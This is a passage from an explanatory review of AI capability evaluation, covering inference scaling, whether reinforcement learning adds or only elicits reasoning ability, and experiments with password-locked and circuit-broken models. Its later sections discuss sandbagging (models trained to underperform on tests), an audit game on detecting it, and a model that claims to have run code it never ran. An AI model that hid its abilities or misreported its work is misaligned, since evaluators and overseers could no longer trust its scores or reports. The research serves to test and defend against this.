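| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |

The last row applied only to programming problems and formal proofs. In the other cases, combining techniques could save at most a factor of about 100 to 1,000, because their gains overlap.

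Ruiloba Portilla found that training compute substitutes for inference compute at a similar rate in newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

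Whether the exchange saves compute depends on how many answers the model will produce. 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model with 289 billion parameters under the 20-to-1 rule, and 10²⁴ FLOP can train one with 91 billion. If the larger model needs 10,000 tokens per answer and the smaller one needs 14 times as many, the smaller model uses about 2×10¹⁶ FLOP more per answer. Training it takes 9×10²⁴ FLOP less, so it uses less compute in total until it has produced about 440 million answers. A company with a billion users could soon pass that number, while a laboratory working on a few hard problems might never reach it.

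Extra thinking cannot replace training indefinitely. If a model's chance of solving a problem is practically zero, more attempts don't help. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every thinking budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools in customer service.

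Spending more compute on answers can let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one on particular tests. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

### The best answer from 21 models

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of multiple attempts to different models. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and calculated the accuracy that ideal selection could reach at each cost.

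The team first considered a hypothetical program that always picked the model most likely to answer each question correctly. Picking the model with the best record over ten attempts would favour models that got lucky, so the team corrected for this. Ideal selection cut the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark.

They then assumed a free and perfect judge that could pick a correct answer whenever any of the 210 attempts contained one. If model l solves a question with probability p_l, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

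$$1 - \prod_{l=1}^{21} (1-p_l)^{10}$$

Applying the pass@k formula across several models reduced errors by an average of 82%, the figure in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*.

That figure exaggerates the gain in two ways. It is an average of the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark, so cutting errors from 2.6% to zero on an easy programming test counts as a 100% improvement. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, which cuts the average error rate by 73%. The paper also says it compares performance at matched cost, but in its detailed results all the attempts together cost an average of $9.34 per question, 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. Fowler and colleagues think that stopping after the first correct answer would make the method much cheaper.

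Because this figure assumes a perfect judge, 95.2% is an upper bound on what any method of choosing among these answers could achieve. A real judge would sometimes choose wrongly and would take compute to run. Such a bound can also be far above what the models know. On GPQA Diamond, which offers four possible answers per question, perfect selection from one answer per model gave 100%. If 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, so that score is almost no evidence of scientific knowledge. The models might also solve more than 95.2% with better tools or longer attempts.

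### Capability as a curve

METR treats a model's capability as a function s(x), where s is the score and x is the amount spent. A single number is enough if the curve soon levels off, but if it is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can achieve. Curves for different models can also cross, so which model is more capable may depend on the budget.

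Capping every model at the same token budget keeps comparisons fair, but it mainly cuts off long tasks. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise with the time a skilled person would take. By its rough figures, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap for some tests because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

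Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. People also cost more when they work for a week instead of an hour, even though their ability is the same. A budget that grows with the cost of human labour would allow for this. METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person becomes better value than the model. This measure depends on both skill and price, so a model's horizon can lengthen when it becomes cheaper to run, even if its parameters stay the same.

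## Whether reinforcement learning adds capability or brings it out

When a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a developer can run a hundred attempts and pick out the good one. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to succeed on most attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it does more than that. Some think it mainly makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally, which they call sharpening. Others think that enough training produces abilities the base model lacked. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, a tester can estimate what it would achieve by sampling the base model many times.

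### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
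4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers become more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Dividing each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives the correct answers a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 2% chance of success produces at least one correct answer in 15% of groups of eight. With a 0.5% chance, it does so in 4% of groups, and with a one-in-a-million chance, in about one group in 125,000.

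RLVR can reinforce only what the model already writes, which is the main theoretical reason to expect sharpening. But the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so practice on easy problems can raise or lower its chance of success on hard ones.

### With enough attempts, the base model wins

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 0.5%. Training rewards the approach that works on A. Afterwards, the model solves A in 60% of attempts but never uses the unusual approach required for B.

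| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 60% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Problem B | 0.5% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Average | 1.25% | 30% | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, the two models do equally well with about 64, and the base model does far better with 1,024.

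*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The paper compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Results were similar in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models for those tests had already had some post-training.

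In one training run, accuracy at a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell, partly because trained models give less varied answers. When Yue's team raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the base model's, the share of problems it could solve given many attempts rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

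Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms. With each one, the trained model's score with one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts (pass@256). They read this gap as a large reserve of capability that training had failed to bring out. That reading is generous, because pass@256 assumes that someone with the answer key picks the right attempt. There may be no training method that can make all those rare successes reliable.

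Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This is expected if RLVR is limited by what a model already writes, since a teacher can supply solutions the student would never have found.

### Do many attempts reward lucky guesses?

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Lucky guesses favour the base model in these comparisons because its answers are more varied.

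Yue's team checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The trained model also solved 25 such problems, 23 of them with valid reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024, the team confirmed valid reasoning for five of the base model's hard problems and four of the trained model's. Those numbers are too small to show which model covers more of AIME, but they show that the base model was not merely guessing. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

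It is harder to define what a model "cannot solve". Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it can produce any solution, unless the sampling program discards unlikely tokens, as theirs did. Nor do 1,024 failures prove that the chance of success is zero, since a model with a one-in-100,000 chance on each attempt would fail all 1,024 times in 99% of such tests. The base model's lead at large k is real for those values of k, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit on what the model can do.

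### Random and wrong rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out existing ability, the rewards might not need to be very informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it scored 49.4% before training.

| What the training rewarded | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
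| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so those 21 points must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as it works through a problem but doesn't run it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with spurious rewards, the share of answers that included code rose to about 90% or more.

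That habit probably explains less than half of the gain. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would lift the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's question, greatly lowers the base models' scores. The starting score was therefore probably too low, and correcting for that may account for some of the remaining gain.

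Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 2% can then rise only to 2.4%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so it never applies. With random rewards, the pushes up and down should cancel out, but the limit affects rare and common tokens differently. Shao's team argue that this makes the model drift towards whatever it already tended to write. In Qwen2.5-Math, that happened to include a useful habit. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

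Memorisation is a rival explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Training with random rewards also did little to improve scores on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. A model that has seen the test may need only a little further training to recall the answers, so a higher score is weak evidence of its ability to reason.

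*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the drift from GRPO's limit is too weak to explain the gains, and it reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also finds no sign that its own training problems were among Qwen's listed sources, though this doesn't settle whether Qwen had seen the *test* problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits.

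An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes memorised training problems a less likely explanation. It replaced the problems with strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. The outcome depended sharply on whether the random tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. The instruction alone seems to have prompted some useful behaviour, which training then made more common.

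The improvement from random rewards is good evidence that some RLVR gains require no new skill. It doesn't show that all gains are like this, because correct rewards still produced a gain nearly 8 points larger than random ones did, and in OLMo only correct rewards helped much.

### Getting the same gain by sampling

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, a better way of sampling should achieve the same result without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method called power sampling. The method aims to choose each complete answer with probability proportional to p⁴, where p is the probability the base model gives that answer. This shifts probability heavily toward answers that were already likely.

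The usual way to make a model's output less random is to lower the temperature, which makes the model favor the more probable choices for each token more strongly. Power sampling instead favors the more probable complete answers. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, while another leads to three answers at 20% each. Ordinary sampling picks the first word 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 reduces this to 16%, because the second word is more probable, at 60%. Power sampling raises it to 84%, because the most probable complete answer begins with the first word.

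Calculating p⁴ for every possible answer is impossible, so the program approximates it. It writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, writes a new continuation, and decides whether to keep it by comparing the probabilities of the two versions. This took about nine times as many tokens as writing a single answer.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RLVR on mathematics |
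|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling came close to RLVR, but lowering the temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points it gained over ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling at full randomness is a weak baseline, and much of what looks like hidden reasoning ability in this table comes from picking unlikely tokens less often. The 60-point win in the last row reflects a training run that damaged the model more than it reflects the strength of power sampling.

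Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. RLVR raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave no consistent gain over always taking the most probable token. It also left 22% of answers unfinished, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. The approximation may therefore have failed on long answers. If so, the result is evidence against this sampler more than against the idea of sharpening.

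Zhang's team then ran the base and trained models side by side. The program took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

| Method | Accuracy at one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
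| Trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The program took only about 4% of the tokens from the trained model but recovered 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model start with the trained model's most common opening word recovered 35% of the gain.

A small share of tokens can contain a lot of guidance, so the base model's writing 96% of the text is weaker support for sharpening than it seems. An average answer had about 6,200 tokens, of which the program borrowed about 250. None of these was the base model's top choice, so each had a probability of at most one half. The chance that the base model would make all 250 choices by itself is below 1 in 10⁷⁴. This isn't its chance of solving the problem, because many other sequences of choices would also lead to a correct answer.

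Accuracy can also improve without losing so much variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

### Evidence that training adds something

Reinforcement learning can in effect give a model the ability to complete a long task by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If practice on easier tasks raises each step to 90%, the trained model will succeed 35% of the time.

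Agent tasks are the natural place to look for this effect. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. They gave each model 64 attempts at 100 problems of each kind.

| Problems | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool or any training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
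| Questions that need two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expands capability on tasks that require one search to build on another, but their numbers are too small to support this. These tasks showed five gains and one loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Chance could also explain the three gains and three losses in mathematics. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time and is some evidence of expansion. But the two kinds gained equally, which undercuts the claim that the expansion depends on one search building on another.

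The comparison with imitation is more convincing. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, the fine-tuned model solved only 73 of the dependent-search questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model could not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. Even so, they describe the mechanism as a shift towards the base model's most effective existing strategies, which is close to what the sharpening view predicts.

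Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a clearer gap between trained and base models on four kinds of task, including programming, database queries and a simple navigation game. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yet when both models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better next action in only 47% of programming cases and 43% of cases in the game. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, however, the trained model chose the better next action about two thirds of the time. In programming, it went on to complete 38.5% of these tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

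When Zhu's team allowed only a few turns per attempt, the trained models' lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. An agent that is better at recovering still needs enough turns to do so. So whether training appears to have expanded an agent's abilities depends on the number of turns as well as the number of attempts.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated how much more probable each successful run was under the trained model than under the base model. For the trained model's own runs, the natural logarithm of this ratio averaged about 228, or a factor of 10⁹⁹. They suggest that this is why the base model doesn't catch up. But the ratio measures the probability of a run's exact wording, including all the reasoning, so a change of style such as always opening with "Alright" would also increase it. The success rates over many attempts are better evidence.

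An argument on the other side has the same weakness. Yue's team found that the base model gave the trained model's answers a high average probability per token, and concluded that it could already have written them. But they tested only two problems, and the average can be high even when a few crucial tokens are very unlikely.

Longer training may also matter. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as the main example supporting the optimistic view that reinforcement learning adds capability. ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. This is consistent with the results on mathematics, where base models were trained on vast amounts of relevant text and have much more capability to bring out. *RL Grokking Recipe* itself trained a model in stages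 on artificial programming problems, and the model reached a perfect score on one family of them. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the problems were designed to require unfamiliar strategies.

On familiar problems, reinforcement learning seems to bring out existing capability more than it adds new capability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This was an easy test, because the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average. The paper also found that brief training mostly fixed answer formatting, while longer training modestly improved reasoning.

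*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2026, still reports that reinforcement learning has largely not taken models past the limits of their base versions. It attributes this to sparse rewards, the huge number of possible actions and models learning only from their own attempts. But these experiments were all far smaller than training runs at the leading laboratories. The largest model Yue's team tested had 32 billion parameters, and the 2026 studies of agents used models of 4 to 7 billion. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model past its base. Outsiders can't repeat their test on frontier models, because developers rarely release the base versions.

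### How much information must training supply?

Another approach is to measure how small a change is enough to produce the improvement. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Elizabeth Donoway and others, 2025) fine-tuned only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

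One hundred parameters at 32 bits each hold 400 bytes, about three or four sentences of plain text. That is far too little to describe how to do algebra, so the model must already have contained most of what it needed. But "up to half" is the best case, and the easiest part of such a gap to close may be learning how to format an answer. The experiment also concerns fine-tuning in general, so it supports the sharpening view of RLVR only by analogy.

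Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, one records how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of one quarter, the cost is 2 bits. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how much more each answer cost than it would cost the finished model:

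$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 0.5 after ten examples, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The second stays at 2 bits for 600 examples before it improves, so its EDL is 600 × 1.5 = 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first apparently only had to learn which of its skills to use, while the second had to learn something new.

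Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if training brings out an existing skill, because each further example adds less. If training teaches a new skill, the EDL per example may rise at first, since a skill with many parts may not work until the model has seen most of them. If the answers are random, the EDL should be about zero however long the training lasts, because nothing the model learns helps with new examples.

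The paper also previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a small set of parameters began to do worse than fine-tuning all of them once each parameter in the small set had to absorb too much information. The threshold was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicited an ability the model already had, and more than 1 bit when it taught a new one. The paper has no theory that predicts these thresholds.

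The measure does not yet cover reinforcement learning, but a rough limit on the information that rewards supply is easy to calculate. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer on average. Yue's team used 128 problems with eight answers each in every training step, which gives at most 1,024 bits per step. At that rate, 300 steps would supply at most 307,200 bits, or about 38 kilobytes. The real figure would be lower because many rewards are predictable. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time, for example, the average attempt supplies only about 0.05 bits. But 38 kilobytes leaves room for a lot of new skill, so this limit alone doesn't support either side. Random rewards supply no information about which answers are correct, so Shao's result is a clean case of elicitation, provided the model hadn't memorised the test.

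The distinction between teaching and eliciting is not sharp. EDL has no natural cut-off between the two, and it changes with the training algorithm, so a poor algorithm can make an existing skill look new. It also may not separate learning a skill from learning the answer format. A skill can also be partly present before training. In one of the previewed experiments, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100.

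Counting attempts also makes latent capability a matter of degree. Picking one answer out of k takes log₂ k bits, so a test with 1,024 attempts can reveal only abilities that about ten bits of guidance would bring out. An ability that needs 30 bits would look entirely new in that test, although 30 bits is very little information. Researchers can create a clearer case of latent capability by hiding an ability they know a model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover such abilities.

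## Testing whether elicitation finds hidden capability

When a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the tester failed to elicit it, and the score is the same in both cases. The better the elicitation, the more strongly a failure suggests that the ability is missing. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do some task. If the tester's methods would elicit an existing ability 90% of the time, a failed attempt lowers that chance to 2.4%. If they would elicit it only half the time, a failed attempt lowers the chance to 11%.

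To interpret a low score, testers need to know how often their methods miss an ability the model has. Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so researchers have built models with deliberately hidden abilities.

### Which failures to count

METR's elicitation guidelines let testers discount spurious failures, which are cheap to fix. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and keep track of long tasks.
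2. Run it on a set of development tasks, find the main causes of failure, and fix them by changing the scaffold or training the model. Stop when the major causes are gone, or when the top five are fixed and new ones keep appearing.
3. Run the model on separate test tasks and work out why each failed run failed.
4. Discount the spurious failures, either by fixing them or by simply counting the runs as successes, and leave the others in the score.

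The last step gives the tester a lot of discretion. If a model completes 22 of 40 test tasks and the tester judges 6 of the 18 failures easy to fix, the score rises from 55% to 70%, even if nobody has made the fixes. METR therefore suggests that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and that the mistake should recur in the same direction. Repeatedly giving up with most of the token budget unused meets both conditions, but sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens a plan will take does not, since no simple instruction would correct it.

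The pattern of scores can also reveal problems. Success should fall steadily as tasks get harder, so failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest lucky guesses. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the tester has tuned the model to particular tasks. METR wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to improve it.

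AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and proper separation of training and test data. AISI's researchers also report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. Good records let others judge how hard a tester tried, but not how often such efforts miss a real ability. To estimate that, METR suggests trying the elicitation procedure on a model with a planted ability.

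### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Their training data included good answers to problems with a password and a much weaker model's answers to problems without one. They could then use the password to measure the model's true ability, and try to recover that ability without it.

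On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, needed only a few hundred examples. A worked solution gives a model much more information about how to behave than a choice among four letters, which carries at most two bits and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject also unlocked performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

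The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their true ability, however many examples they were trained on. This is a problem when the model being tested is better at the task than the people or models available to write examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from those tests.

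The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good solution but a program can check one. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each round and then trained on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model had learned to imitate a weak model that rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

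### Which techniques recover the most

*The Elicitation Game* compared more techniques and introduced a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of locked model, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning got past the tougher lock. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it, and its results suggest that combining techniques helps.

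Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured the share of the hidden performance that each technique recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{unlocked}} - S_{\text{locked}}}$$

where S is the score. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%. Adding random noise to the parameters, which some researchers had hoped would disrupt the lock, recovered 3% at most.

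Le and colleagues also recovered 94% to 101% with a different form of steering. The usual form pushes the model's internal activity a fixed distance in some direction. Theirs sets the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model is answering properly. Steering therefore failed in the earlier paper at least partly because of the version used. But the new version needs a few examples of the model performing well, which a tester looking for an unknown ability doesn't have. When the team didn't use the password at all, recovery in one test fell to about 28%.

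Everything Le and colleagues tried failed on the tougher lock, circuit-breaking. On a circuit-broken model they had built, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%, though the model performed almost as well as the original when given the password. A competent attempt at fine-tuning, the recommended technique, can therefore miss an ability the model still has. The measured recovery also depends on the scoring method. On a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, steering appeared to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and genuine recovery was 35%.

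*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) complicates the case for fine-tuning. It tested several techniques on the same kinds of locked model, using a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each. The table gives accuracy.

| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
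|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Showing five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding noise to the parameters | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

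The last technique trains only some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It groups heads whose activity tends to vary together, then picks those that lose the most links to their own group when the model underperforms.

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did far worse than simple prompts, probably because Niyigaba and colleagues used only a few demonstrations. Greenblatt's team had already found that multiple-choice tasks need hundreds. The demonstrations also came from MMLU, which may have been too unlike the questions the models had learned to get wrong. Fine-tuning still looks like the best single technique when there are enough good examples of the right task. But no technique came first in every column, so a tester who tries only one can easily underestimate a model.

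### Unlocking or teaching?

Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching the model something new, so a large gain doesn't prove that the capability was already there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI in which one team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform on certain tests, and another team had to identify which. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in the underperforming models. Yet the second team classified only two of the five correctly, partly because ordinary models improved too, two of them by 10 points each on a benchmark.

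Some of the gains clearly came from learning the test. Most models reached almost 100% at tic-tac-toe after seeing one winning game, because their opponent always played the same moves and they could copy that game. On hacking challenges, fine-tuning raised one locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so treating the fine-tuning gain as hidden capability would have overstated that capability nearly threefold. The team also picked the stage of training with the highest score on the evaluation itself, which favours lucky results. Overestimating matters less when a tester only wants an upper bound.

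One way to separate the two effects is to restrict how much the model can learn. Donoway's earlier experiments suggested that bringing out an existing skill takes changes to few parameters. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to unwanted behaviours. They fine-tune a random fraction p of the trainable parameters on examples of a behaviour and calculate

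$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

If the model already has the behaviour, R should be high even when p is small. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, and R for that behaviour was 0.64 with 5% of the parameters trained. R was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search for prompts had failed to find in the model. The method also distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matched controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. However, the results depend on the fraction of parameters trained, because models learn nothing when it is too small and all of them learn the behaviour when it is too large.

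The results concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Google's Gemma 3 needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn one of the comparison behaviours, answering English questions in Greek, although it can presumably write Greek when asked. Safety training may also make a model slow to learn a behaviour such as recommending drugs, whether or not an unusual prompt would trigger it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and nobody has shown that it finds hidden skills such as programming.

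### Planted abilities and undiscovered ones

A password-locked model has learned to do the hidden task, then learned to do it badly when the prompt lacks the password. Elicitation only has to get it to do the task well without the password. An undiscovered ability may be quite different. Nobody had trained the language models of 2020 to hide step-by-step reasoning, but eliciting it still took a new idea about how to use them.

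Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their models may be easier to unlock than natural cases. The lock may be a simple rule, while a natural failure could depend on context in complicated ways. Special training on the task may have made the ability easier to elicit. The locked models had also learned to make weak but genuine attempts, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

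They tested part of this concern on small models that were trained with the lock from the start, instead of having it added afterwards. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. This is only limited reassurance, because the models had just 18 million parameters and only applied simple functions to short lists of numbers.

Le's team found more direct evidence that the way an ability is hidden matters. They compared models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and found that a different internal direction controlled performance in each case. Steering along the direction found in prompted models recovered about 0% of the lost performance in password-locked ones. A steering method that works on planted abilities may therefore fail on natural ones. Fine-tuning may carry over better because it doesn't require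 finding the direction first, but this is a guess.

If a technique can't recover a planted ability, testers have good reason to distrust it. Success is weaker evidence, because planted abilities are probably easier to recover than ones that are hidden naturally. Testers also learn little from these experiments about what tools, scaffolds or large amounts of further training could add, since the password shows only what a model can already do when prompted.

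### When a low score supports an upper bound

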